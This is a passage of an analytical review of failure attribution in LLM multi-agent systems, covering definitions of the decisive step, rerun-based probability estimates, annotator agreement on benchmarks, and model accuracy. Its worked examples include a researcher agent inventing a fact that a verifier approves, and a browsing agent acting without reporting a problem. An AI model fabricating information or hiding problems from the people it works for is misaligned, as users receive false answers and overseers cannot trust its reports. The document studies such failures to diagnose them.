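*AgenTracer* (2025), Jin and colleagues, and *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) use essentially the same definition. Choosing the earliest mistake gives a single answer, but the run may have had more than one cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may qualify and takes the earliest to match the benchmark.

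The definition leaves open what happens after the corrected step. Consider a system that has to find out when a museum opened:

1. A researcher agent misspells the museum's name in a search.
2. It searches again with the right spelling.
3. It doesn't find the opening year, so it invents one.
4. A writer agent puts the year into a draft answer.
5. A verifier agent, whose job is to check facts, approves the draft.
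6. The orchestrator sends the answer, which is wrong.

The misspelling was harmless because the researcher corrected it at once. But Zhang and colleagues say that after a step is corrected, later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that if the misspelling is corrected, the researcher also finds the real year at step 3, so the run succeeds and the misspelling counts as the decisive step. Any first mistake would pass the test in the same way.

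Zhang and colleagues can't have meant this, because they say their annotators picked out the most severe mistakes, the ones that lead directly to failure. But the most severe mistake may not be the earliest decisive one, and they admit that severity can be subjective.

A more natural reading is that the same agents carry on from the corrected step, which is how Jin and colleagues re-run the system. However, the agents can still make mistakes, and they don't behave identically every time. After someone corrects the misspelling, the researcher may happen to find the right year, and the misspelling will look decisive again. Correcting the invented year may seem to make no difference if the writer then makes an unrelated mistake at step 4.

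Repeating the test can make this worse if one success is enough to blame the step. *CausalFlow* (2026) generates several corrections for a step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. If the museum system succeeds about half the time when it restarts from step 1, five attempts will include at least one success about 97% of the time, even if the spelling is never corrected.

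### One run, several answers

Even setting chance aside, researchers disagree about which step to blame for the wrong year. Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have been enough, since at step 5 the verifier could have rejected the draft and sent the researcher agent back to look again. Both mistakes are decisive, and the rule in Who&When selects step 3 because it came first.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step in its benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Its definition would select step 5 here. The paper discusses a case much like this one and argues that the run is still recoverable until the verifier misses the invention.

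"Inevitable" is hard to apply strictly. Chen and colleagues' formula requires every feasible continuation of the run to fail, but a language model can produce almost any output. The orchestrator might have checked the year itself at step 6, so failure was not inevitable until it sent the answer. Chen and colleagues choose step 5 because they also consider roles, and the verifier was responsible for catching such errors. That is reasonable, but it makes the label depend on how the developer assigned the roles. In a system with no verifier, the same invented fact would presumably be counted as the researcher's failure. Adding a verifier could therefore lower the researcher's failure count even if the researcher invented facts as often as before.

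*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions that can conflict. It defines the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, which suggests step 5. But its annotators worked backward from the end of the run to the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover". Nobody corrected the year, so that procedure leads to step 3. The paper's instructions for an automated judge also lead to step 3, because they have the judge go through the run from the start and stop at the first failure that wasn't later resolved.

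Barke and colleagues argue that Who&When sometimes labels the wrong step as the cause of a failure. In one real example, it labels step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't get some documents. The orchestrator then gave the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded a file but tried to open it at a path that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues attribute the failure to that mistake, at step 33. They make a good case against step 3, because the system had found another way to get the documents. But calling the mistake at step 33 "unrecoverable" seems too strong, because the file had apparently been saved somewhere else and a later step could have opened it, although none did.

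*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but did not. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reruns an agent's decision and everything after it, then selects the latest step where this still changes the outcome. Shah chose the latest step because rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also gives the agents another chance at the step that mattered.

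| Rule | What it selects | Museum run |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Earliest mistake whose correction brings success | Step 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Point where failure becomes inevitable, given the agents' roles | Step 5 |
| Barke and colleagues, as applied | Earliest failure that nobody later resolved | Step 3 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | First step where the agent had enough information but still went wrong | Step 3, if the search results contained the year |
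| Shah | Last step where deciding again changes the outcome | Step 5, if the verifier sometimes catches the invention |

These answers can all rest on the same account of what happened in the run. The choice of rule may matter a lot in practice, since Barke and colleagues marked the same step as Who&When in only 16 of 44 shared runs.

### Two mistakes that are each enough

Suppose a travel system writes down the wrong date at step 2 and the wrong city at step 4, then buys a ticket. Correcting only one of these mistakes still produces the wrong ticket, so under the usual definition neither step is decisive and the failure has no cause.

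Philosophers call this overdetermination. J. L. Mackie held that we ordinarily think of a cause as necessary in the circumstances, meaning the effect would not have happened without it. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* lists overdetermination among the problems for that view.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that handles the travel case. In *Causes and Explanations*, they represent a situation as a set of equations that state how each event depends on others. In a standard example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest, lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. With the match in place, removing the lightning makes no difference. But *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains that the lightning still counts as a cause, because the fire would depend on it if nobody had dropped the match.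 The match counts for the same reason. By this test, the wrong date and the wrong city are both causes of the useless ticket.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) instead treats the match and the lightning as parts of one cause, because the outcome changes only if both do. This definition is more useful to a developer because the developer has to correct both the date and the city to repair the run.

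*DCFA* (2026) picks one step by choosing the mistake whose correction reduces the failure most. That can work if failure comes in degrees. If the date were only a day off, correcting the city would save most of the trip. But if the evaluator only records whether the ticket is right, correcting either mistake alone doesn't reduce the failure, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Two mistakes that are harmful only together

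Suppose one agent writes 3 April as "03/04", with the day first. Another agent reads the month first and books a hotel for 4 March. Either convention would have worked if both agents had used it. Changing either agent's behaviour would have prevented the error, so both steps are decisive. The usual rule assigns the failure to the agent that wrote the date only because it acted first.

Mackie's best-known example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit needed something flammable nearby to start the fire, and a fire could also have started in other ways. Mackie still called it a cause because it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough. The written date and the reading of it are both causes in this sense, as are the invented year and the verifier's approval in the museum run, and Mackie's account doesn't give the earlier one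 priority in either case.

The second part of *Causes and Explanations* distinguishes causes from explanations. If it takes two arsonists' matches to burn a forest, each match is a cause, but under reasonable assumptions about what the listener knows, neither alone explains the fire. Similarly, a label that names only the invented year doesn't explain the failure to a developer who knows there is a verifier, because they will still ask why it approved the draft.

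Another option is to split the responsibility, as Shah does with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the people or things that jointly produced it. For the hotel booking, the calculation starts with a run that has neither problem and adds them one at a time. The first problem added does no harm and the second causes the failure, so averaging over both orders gives each half the responsibility. In a synthetic test with two steps that caused failure only together, Shah's program estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and the share of an irrelevant third step at about zero.

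But the wrong date and wrong city on the plane ticket also get half each, because whichever mistake comes first ruins the ticket, the second adds nothing, and the shares are averaged over both orders. Correcting either step would save the hotel booking, while the plane ticket needs both corrections, and a developer can't tell from the shares alone which situation applies.

### Omissions and bad instructions

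An omission doesn't happen at any particular step. Suppose no agent checks whether a traveller needs a visa, and the traveller is turned away at the airport. A check at any of the first nine steps would have prevented this. The earliest of these was step 1, when the orchestrator was still reading the request, but it seems odd to blame the orchestrator for not checking for a visa requirement at that point.

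*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) notes that a causal model is not always enough to determine what caused what. One solution is to add assumptions about what normally happens or ought to happen. If the system has an agent for travel documents, that agent should have checked the visa rules, so its failure to check them is abnormal. Nobody would expect the hotel agent to check them. If no agent had that job, the problem is in the system's design, and any step that an annotator names will be somewhat arbitrary.

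The cause is even harder to identify when an instruction is wrong and the agent also carries it out badly. Suppose a user asks for total sales in March, but the orchestrator tells an analyst agent to add up the figures for April, and the analyst gets the sum wrong. Correcting only the sum would produce the right total for the wrong month. If the instruction is corrected, the analyst has to add up different figures and may get them right this time, so the instruction is decisive in some reruns and not in others.

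It also isn't obvious what the analyst should have done. If it should have followed the instruction accurately, correcting its step could not have saved the run. But if it could see the user's request and should have questioned the month, its step was decisive. Similarly, whether the phone agent's failed login attempt was decisive depends on whether it should have obeyed the supervisor or followed the documentation.

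### The definition in probabilities

Since reruns vary, a better version of the definition compares success rates. For each step, restart the run many times with the step corrected and many times with the step left as it was:

effect of step t = P(success if step t is corrected) − P(success if step t is left as it was)

The agents continue freely after step t in both sets of reruns, so any luck later in the run affects both rates equally. Suppose the museum system behaves as follows:

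- From step 3, the researcher invents the year in half of all runs.
- If it finds the real year, the system succeeds 80% of the time.
- If it invents one, the verifier catches it 20% of the time.
- After a catch, the system succeeds 65% of the time, because fewer steps remain in which to finish.
- If the verifier misses the invention, the run always fails.

If the invented year at step 3 is left in place, the success rate is 0.20 × 0.65 = 13%. The success rate from step 1 is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 13% = 46.5%, with or without the misspelling.

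| Mistake | Success if corrected | Success if left as it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, misspelled search | 46.5% | 46.5% | 0 points |
| Step 3, invented year | 80% | 13% | 67 points |
| Step 5, missed invention | 65% | 0% | 65 points |

The harmless misspelling now correctly scores zero, but steps 3 and 5 are almost tied. With 50 reruns for each of the four rates involved, the 2-point difference between their effects has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take roughly 4,800 reruns for each rate. A slightly better verifier would also reverse the true order. If it caught 25% of inventions instead of 20%, the effect of step 3 would fall to about 64 points, below that of step 5.

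*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an agent's chance of success just before and just after a step in a failed run, estimating each chance by restarting the agent repeatedly from that point. A step's share of responsibility is the drop in that chance divided by the chance of success at the start. The shares sum to 1 because the drops add up to the starting chance. In the museum run, the chance falls from 46.5% to 13% at step 3, where the agent invents information, and from 13% to zero at step 5, where it misses the check. The invention therefore gets 72% of the responsibility and the missed check 28%.

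These shares separate the two steps clearly, but an agent's share can shrink as its mistake becomes more common. Suppose the researcher gets worse and invents the year in 95% of runs. The chance of success before step 3 is then only about 16%, so inventing a year lowers it by 3 points. The researcher's share of the responsibility falls from 72% to 20%, although correcting its mistake would still raise the success rate by 67 points. This happens because Shen and colleagues compare each action with what the agent does on average, and a mistake the agent nearly always makes is barely worse than its average. This suits their purpose of deciding when to restart a run, but a developer who wants a lasting fix is often looking for habitual mistakes like this one.

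Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that many failures have no single decisive step. One step accounted for at least half of the drop in the agent's chances of success in only 17 of 47 failed coding runs. In the other 30, the agent's chances declined more gradually.

They also define a point of no return, a measurable version of Chen and colleagues' "inevitable". It is the earliest step after which they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 15% and stays there. With enough reruns, the museum run would reach that point at step 3, because its chance of success after that step is 13%. If the limit were 10%, it would reach that point at step 5.

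Anyone who runs these comparisons has to decide how much to correct. If the researcher agent also saved the invented year in a shared database, changing its message would leave the wrong entry there for other agents to find. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore distinguish the effect of what an agent is shown from the total effect of an error, which includes any changes the error made to the environment.

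### What the trace can settle

A complete trace shows which agent made up the year, whether the search results contained it, and what the verifier received before approving the draft. If a trace records only the agents' outputs, these facts may be unclear. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the output-only logs.

A trace doesn't show what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who only reads a finished run can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurred alongside it. Their objection applies to much of the work on attribution, including some that defines causes by what a correction would change. Xia and colleagues, for example, say their automated judge reasons about the correction from the log instead of carrying it out. An experienced reader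 may often guess right, and for the museum run the guess would be easy, but the success rates in the table could only come from reruns.

Even with exact success rates, whether to blame step 3 or step 5 depends on what we expect of each agent. Someone who thinks a researcher agent should never invent facts will blame step 3, but someone who added a verifier because they expect researchers to make mistakes will blame step 5. Halpern and Pearl make the related point that any causal claim is true only relative to a particular model, and that two similar models can lead to different conclusions.

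Annotators should therefore have a written rule that states which mistake to choose when several qualify, what each agent was responsible for, and whether a correct action means obeying instructions or serving the user. Without one, two people can agree on every fact about a run and still mark different steps. A developer could instead record both steps and the effect of correcting each. Which one to fix may then depend on something outside the trace. For example, a stricter verifier would also catch facts that other agents invent, but it might reject more good answers.

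## How far experts agree on the decisive step

Two experts can read the same failed run and choose different decisive steps, even with a written rule. This matters to developers who use the chosen step to plan a fix. It also matters to anyone building an automatic attribution tool, because benchmarks such as Who&When score a tool by how often it matches the experts' labels.

### The labels in Who&When

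Zhang and colleagues divided their 184 runs equally among three experts, so only one person labelled each run at first. That expert named one agent and one step, gave a reason, and noted any doubt. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their annotations. They discussed the doubtful runs until they all agreed, and then each expert checked some of another's labels. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

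The discussions probably caught many mistakes, but this procedure can't produce a kappa, because the experts didn't all label the same runs independently. For most runs, one person chose the label, and a colleague later saw and accepted it.

The experts' instructions, which *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces, also differ from the published definition of a decisive step. Under these instructions, annotators choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then mark that agent's first mistake. In the museum run, the researcher agent misspelled a search at step 1 and invented a year at step 3. An annotator who followed the instructions literally would blame the researcher for the invention but mark the harmless misspelling. The experts presumably used more judgement than that, but they may not all have used it in the same way.

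### A second look at 29 runs

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the longer runs in Who&When. In these, Magentic-One, a system whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and read files, tried to answer questions from a benchmark called GAIA. They judged the label uncertain in 14 of the 29, for three reasons that sometimes overlap:

- In 9 runs, the system made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive mistake.
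- In 5 runs, two agents shared the blame.
- In 7 runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

One run has the first two problems. The system had to find a picture in a NASA archive, and it tried scrolling, then using a calendar, then scrolling again, and finally guessing the pattern of the web addresses. Who&When's label for the decisive step is step 32, when the browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom as instructed. But during the calendar attempt, the orchestrator told that agent to click on a year that the calendar didn't offer, and the agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. Either the orchestrator or the browsing agent could have prevented that mistake.

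The rule of choosing the earliest decisive mistake should settle some of these cases in favour of the first attempt. The experts didn't always follow it. In another run, an agent failed to unzip a file at step 24, but the experts marked faulty code at step 51, during the second attempt, as the decisive mistake.

The case notes also show an inconsistency that Ma and colleagues don't discuss. In five runs, the experts labeled the step where the model provider's content filter caused an error. Five other runs also ended with a content-filter error, but the experts labeled much earlier steps, where the reviewers found no obvious mistake. A filter error isn't really an agent's mistake, but the instructions required the experts to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

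We can't tell from these 29 runs how many labels are doubtful in the whole dataset. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the uncertain share is about 31% to 66%, and 126 of the 184 runs come from other systems and have at most ten steps. The reviewers had seen the original labels, and they argue in their paper for testing corrections instead of relying on labels, so they had some reason to look for doubt. Still, their notes on each run contain specific objections that a reader can check, and many are convincing.

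### When experts mark every wrong step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three experts independently marked the steps they considered wrong in 289 runs. The experts had from five to more than ten years of experience in AI, and each spent about 115 hours on the task. They could mark any number of steps, but had to explain each mark and say what the agent should have done.

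Of the steps marked by at least one of the three experts, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the other two also marked it only about 48% of the time on average. Kappa can therefore be at most about 0.48, and would be lower if the experts marked a large share of all steps.

In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable attributions, because experts disagree about how the system should have approached the task. One expert might expect the system to search the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. Such differences surely explain some of the disagreement, but the design of the annotation task also made disagreement more likely.

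Suppose three experts mark the mistakes in the museum run. The first marks only the invented year at step 3. The second marks that and the verifier's approval at step 5. The third marks both, plus the misspelling at step 1, the draft at step 4 and the final answer at step 6. Of the five marked steps, all three experts marked step 3 (20%), two marked step 5 (20%), and only one marked the other three (60%). This is close to the pattern in MP-Bench. Yet the experts differ mainly in how minor a mistake has to be before they ignore it, and all three might have chosen step 3 if they had to name one decisive step.

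The instructions made such differences count more. They asked whether each action was correct, which is a much broader question than whether it decided the outcome. They also told the experts to mark every occurrence of a repeated mistake. If an agent scrolls down a page ten times and only one expert thinks it should have used the search box, that single difference counts as ten disagreements.

Choosing one step can have the opposite problem of hiding disagreement. Two experts may disagree about how much the verifier was to blame, but they will give the same label if they must always choose the earlier mistake.

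### Studies with higher agreement

Chen and colleagues measured agreement on TraceElephant before their three annotators discussed any labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The step figure means that two annotators chose exactly the same step in roughly two thirds of runs if all mismatches count equally, and in fewer if nearby steps get partial credit. It isn't clear how many of the 220 runs these figures cover, because Chen and colleagues also say they divided the runs among the annotators.

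For SymFail, Luan and colleagues had three annotators independently choose one event, such as an agent's message or a tool call, in each of 536 failed runs. All three chose the same event in 396 runs (73.9%), and at least two did in 514 (95.9%). By MP-Bench's measure, which covers every event that at least one annotator chose, 57% of events were chosen by all three annotators and 26% by only one. Agreement was still much higher than in MP-Bench.

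Luan and colleagues didn't correct this figure for chance, and chance agreement may be high enough to matter. In 71% of the runs, only two or three events come before the one in the final label. If two annotators ignored the trace and guessed early positions at the rates found in the final labels, they would agree on about 28% of runs. Two annotators actually agreed on 81% on average, which gives a corrected score of roughly 0.74, still a good level of agreement.

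However, a developer usually needs to know what went wrong as well as where. All three annotators agreed on the event, its type, the primary category and the full set of categories in only 39.2% of runs.

For comparison, annotators in a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked for the first false step in 18 traces of reasoning by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. If choices one step apart count as agreement, the 43% rises to 64%.

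| Study | Runs or traces | What each annotator chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | One agent and one step | No independent comparison |
| In and colleagues | 289 | Every wrong step | All three marked 16.2% of marked steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 220 | One agent and one step | α 0.72 (agent), 0.64 (step) |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 | One event | All three agreed in 73.9% of runs |
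| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 18 | First false step | Pairs agreed 43.4% of the time |

Stricter rules probably explain some of the higher agreement. Chen and colleagues told annotators to consider which agent was responsible for catching a mistake. Luan and colleagues trained their annotators beforehand and asked for the earliest event where someone could have acted on the error. By contrast, In and colleagues gave no guidance on what a correct run should look like, because they wanted independent views. But a strict rule isn't enough by itself. Annotators in the reasoning study had a clear rule and didn't have to divide blame among agents, yet they still chose different steps more than half the time.

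Fuller traces may also have helped, since TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving people the same runs with and without the inputs.

Shorter runs can't explain the agreement in TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues count an average of 29.3 model calls in its Magentic-One runs, compared with 28.8 in Who&When, and 20.5 in its runs on automatically assembled teams, compared with 9.6. In SymFail, though, most labels fall early in the run, which may have made the task easier because an annotator looking for the earliest error often had to consider only a few events.

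### How often models match the labels

Zhang and colleagues reported that their best method named the labelled step in 14.2% of runs. This step accuracy is the average of four scores for GPT-4o, covering short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would have averaged 11.6%.

Later work shows that much of this was due to the setup. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o a whole log and asked for the number of the decisive step, it often gave a number higher than that of the last step. The steps weren't numbered in the original prompt. Numbering them more than doubled GPT-4o's accuracy, with no change to the model or the labels.

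The table compares these results with those from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models. The short runs come from automatically assembled teams and the long ones from Magentic-One.

| Model and setup | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, without the answer | 15.3% | 8.8% |
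| GPT-4o, whole log, with the answer | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| The same, with numbered steps | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5, with numbered steps and the experts' instructions | 45.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Claude Opus 4.8's 39.3% on long runs is 11 of 28, with a confidence interval of about 24% to 58%, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Terra on those runs is only weak evidence that it is better. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

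Specialised methods do about as well. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% accuracy for the step and 72.3% for the agent, using a method that filters out less relevant parts of the log before a model makes its choice. Every method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* identifies agents more accurately than steps, and the experts who labelled TraceElephant also agreed more about agents than about steps.

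Xia and colleagues tested a small model on the long runs and found that many of its answers were more than 30 steps from the labelled step. A distant answer may still be reasonable. In the NASA run, the four attempts began at steps 0, 39, 66 and 88, so a model that placed the decisive step in the last attempt would be more than 50 steps from the label.

### How far the labels explain low scores

In and colleagues claim that the models were capable enough at attribution but scored poorly in earlier results because the benchmark accepted only one answer. Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, comparing accuracy on runs they considered certain with accuracy on runs they considered uncertain.

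| Model | 14 uncertain runs | 15 certain runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% |

GPT-5's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although GPT-4o's could be. Uncertain labels may not be the only cause. The uncertain runs often contain several attempts, which makes them harder to analyse, while the certain group includes the five runs where the label is simply the content-filter error. The reviewers had also compared the models' answers with the labels, and this may have influenced which labels they doubted. Even if the split is fair, GPT-5 missed nearly half of the steps the reviewers considered certain.

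Disagreement among experts also limits the score we should expect from a good model. If two experts choose the same step in two thirds of runs, as TraceElephant's alpha suggests, a model as good as another expert would score about 67%. The best models still score below that on Who&When. But when Barke and colleagues' annotators labelled some of the same runs under a different rule, their labels matched Who&When's in only 16 of 44 cases (36%). Claude Opus 4.8 already matches the Who&When labels about as often as that team of experts did. New experts would have to relabel Who&When under its original instructions to show which figure is the fairer comparison.

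The experiment that In and colleagues ran themselves is weaker support for their claim. They asked each model three times for a list of wrong steps, combined the lists, and compared the result with the experts' marks. Their measure, nDCG, gives more credit for steps that more experts marked and for placing those steps near the top, with a perfect ranking scoring 1. When only the first five steps on each list were counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on short runs, where a random ranking scored 0.31.

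They contrast this with the near-random results on Who&When. But GPT-4o did much better than random once the steps were numbered, even though the benchmark accepted only one answer. The MP-Bench prompt also numbers the steps, and most of the models it tested are newer than GPT-4o. Because the prompt, the models and the scoring all changed together, the experiment can't show how much the scoring contributed.

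A rough comparison of MP-Bench, which accepts several answers, and Who&When, which accepts one, suggests that accepting several helps mainly on short runs. On long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on MP-Bench is 36% of the way from random to perfect, and Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on Who&When is 37% of the way. On short runs, the best results are 69% of the way on MP-Bench and 41% on Who&When. The models and measures differ, so small differences mean nothing, but there is no sign that long runs become easy for models when a benchmark accepts several answers.

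In and colleagues also point out that a model's repeated answers differ from one another, much as the experts' answers do. They treat this as further evidence that failures have several valid attributions, but the answers would also vary if the model were guessing.

Missing information also lowers scores, and the evidence for this cause is clearer because Chen and colleagues changed only the information given to the model. With complete traces, two methods using GPT-4o found the labelled step in 28% and 30% of TraceElephant's runs. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the same methods found it in 16% and 17%. The benchmark accepted only one step as correct in both cases.

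Some benchmarks depend less on experts' opinions because researchers plant a mistake in the run. *BLADE* (2026), for example, covers both natural and planted failures. Researchers know where a planted mistake is, but not whether it was decisive, since another agent may have had a chance to correct it.

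## Resilience engineering's case against the single root cause

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how complex systems keep working as conditions change. It rejects the assumption that a failure has one cause, which underlies arguments about which step was decisive. Its proponents mainly criticize root cause analysis, a family of methods in which investigators start from an accident and keep asking why until they reach a cause whose removal should prevent another accident. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) explains to software engineers that the basic units of an incident are causes in root cause analysis and interactions in resilience engineering.

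Researchers who study agents often think in terms of root causes. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that one agent's error can set off a cascade of failures that "obscure the original root cause". If resilience engineers are right, such a cascade may have no single cause for a better attribution tool to find.

Resilience engineers argue that accidents need several conditions at once, that the same habits produce both success and failure, and that the "root" cause is only the point where the investigator stopped looking.

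### Accidents need several conditions

Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation have many layers of defence, including backup equipment, training and procedures, so a single fault seldom gets through them all. Disasters happen only when several small faults coincide. Because each fault is necessary but not sufficient on its own, Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to name one of them as the root cause.

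But if each condition is necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Suppose an agent system fails on a website when three things coincide: the page has an unusual layout (10% of runs), the orchestrator's instruction was written for the usual one (20%), and the browsing agent doesn't report that the instruction makes no sense there (50%). If these are independent, all three coincide in 1% of runs, and halving any of the three rates would halve the failures. There is no reason to call one of them the root cause rather than the others, but the developer doesn't need a single root cause to reduce failures. They can work on whichever condition is easiest to change, or whichever contributes to the most other failures.

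If a taxonomy allows only one label per run and annotators divide the 100 failures evenly among the three conditions, each condition appears to account for only a third of them, although removing any one condition would prevent all 100. Allowing several labels per run avoids this, but a chart of totals still doesn't show which labels occurred together. A developer could count pairs of labels, but MAST's 14 modes make 91 pairs, and in a collection of 200 traces many would be too rare to rank.

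Cook argues that removing just one condition achieves little, because it only prevents an identical accident, which was already very unlikely given how constantly the hidden faults in a complex system change. This is plausible for a hospital but much less plausible for an agent system, because a developer may run the same model with the same prompts thousands of times, and the same combination of faults will keep coming back.

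Many agents also aren't well defended in the way Cook describes. If the museum system had no verifier, one invented year would be enough to make the answer wrong. Even Ma and colleagues, who were looking for doubtful labels in Who&When, accepted about half of the labels they reviewed. Some of those runs ended with a content-filter error, which can be explained without a theory of complex systems.

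Defenders of root cause analysis also reply that competent investigators already list several contributing factors. HFACS, for example, has categories for causes at levels from the pilot to the head office. In health care, *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr, Waring and Dixon-Woods, 2017) objects that the name encourages a search for one cause, and that hospitals tend to investigate one incident at a time and then adopt weak remedies. But it argues that the method could be valuable if hospitals adapted it properly. The objection to the name applies more to Who&When, where annotators had to choose one step, than to MAST.

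### The same habits produce success and failure

Dekker's (2017) guide to investigating human error describes "the bad apple theory", the view that complex systems would be fine if it weren't for a few unreliable people. Investigators often write as if they believed it. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006, in which 96% of the reports largely blamed the flight crew. In 81%, people were the only reported cause.

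Resilience engineers reply that the behaviour investigators blame is usually also what keeps the system running. Cook argues that everything a practitioner does is a gamble, because the outcome is uncertain when they act. People adapt to shortages, faults and surprises all day, and most of these gambles succeed without anyone noticing. When one fails, hindsight makes it look like a blunder. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) quotes Hollnagel, Woods, Dekker and Cook for the related view that the conditions behind an accident are usually associated with the pursuit of success.

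Dekker and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after debris from its fuel tank struck it. NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule and had gradually come to treat debris strikes as a maintenance issue, which needed less paperwork than a flight safety risk. At the time, this decision resembled thousands of others NASA had to make between flights.

Their other example is Scott Snook's study of how two US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook expected to find serious mistakes by the pilots, the controllers and the task force, but he came away sympathetic to each of them, because their actions made sense in their situation. Dekker and colleagues take this to show that bad effects can happen "with no causes". That conclusion goes too far, because a cause doesn't have to be a fault. In the hotel booking with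 the misread date, neither agent broke a rule, but both helped cause the error.

The more modest claim, that ordinary behaviour can lead to success or failure, fits agents well. An agent that meets an obstacle may retry, rephrase a search or switch tools. Step repetition is common in successful runs as well as failed ones, so a developer who looked only at the failures might forbid it and lose some of the successes that depended on a second try.

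However, a developer can measure how often a gamble succeeds. Suppose a browsing agent that receives a nonsensical instruction succeeds in 30% of runs when it improvises and 60% when it reports the problem. Improvising is then the worse habit, even though it sometimes works. A hospital rarely has enough comparable cases to calculate such rates, but an agent developer can recreate the situation hundreds of times.

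Developers can also reduce hindsight bias in a way that accident investigators seldom can. Since many failed runs end with an answer that looks finished, annotators could label a mix of failed and successful runs without knowing which were which.

### Where the investigator stopped

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Dekker and colleagues discuss Singapore Airlines flight SQ006, whose crew tried to take off from a closed runway in Taipei. The explanation could stop at a burnt-out taxiway light. But international rules on airport lighting didn't formally bind Taiwan because it was outside the United Nations, for reasons that go back to the Chinese civil war. Dekker and colleagues argue that no objective rule determines which of these facts count as causes. The analyst's choice depends on their background, beliefs and purposes.

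An analyst's method also affects which cause they choose. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals and summed up the problem as "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Investigators will find organisational causes if their manual tells them to examine the organisation, and probably won't if it doesn't. Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four published analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, two by each of two methods. The causal factors overlapped by as little as 8% between analyses that used different methods.

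Agent taxonomies have the same effect. MAST has no failure mode for misleading documentation, so an annotator applying it to the failed phone login has to describe something an agent did. Someone using the root causes in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* would probably look first at the mismatch between the format the supervisor supplied and the one the app expected. Each might then recommend a fix the other hadn't considered.

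James Reason had done much to interest investigators in causes far from the accident, but in 1999 he asked whether they were now searching too widely. Remote factors are also present on days without accidents, so they don't explain why one flight crashed and the others didn't. The people running the system usually can't control them either. For example, Taiwan's diplomatic position affected every flight from Taipei, and the airport's managers couldn't change it, though they could replace a light.

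Reason's argument suggests that an investigation should stop at a cause the investigator can change, so the stopping point depends on who is investigating. A developer who buys access to a model can change the prompts, the tools and the division of work, but not the model's training. For the company that trained the model, the training may be the best place to look. The two could study the same failed run and both be right to stop at different causes.

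Reason's other test, whether a factor distinguishes accidents from normal operation, can mislead a developer choosing a fix. A condition that is always present can't explain why one run failed and another succeeded, but changing it may still prevent failures. For example, comparing failed and successful runs won't reveal a fault in the system prompt or the tool documentation, because these are usually the same in every run.

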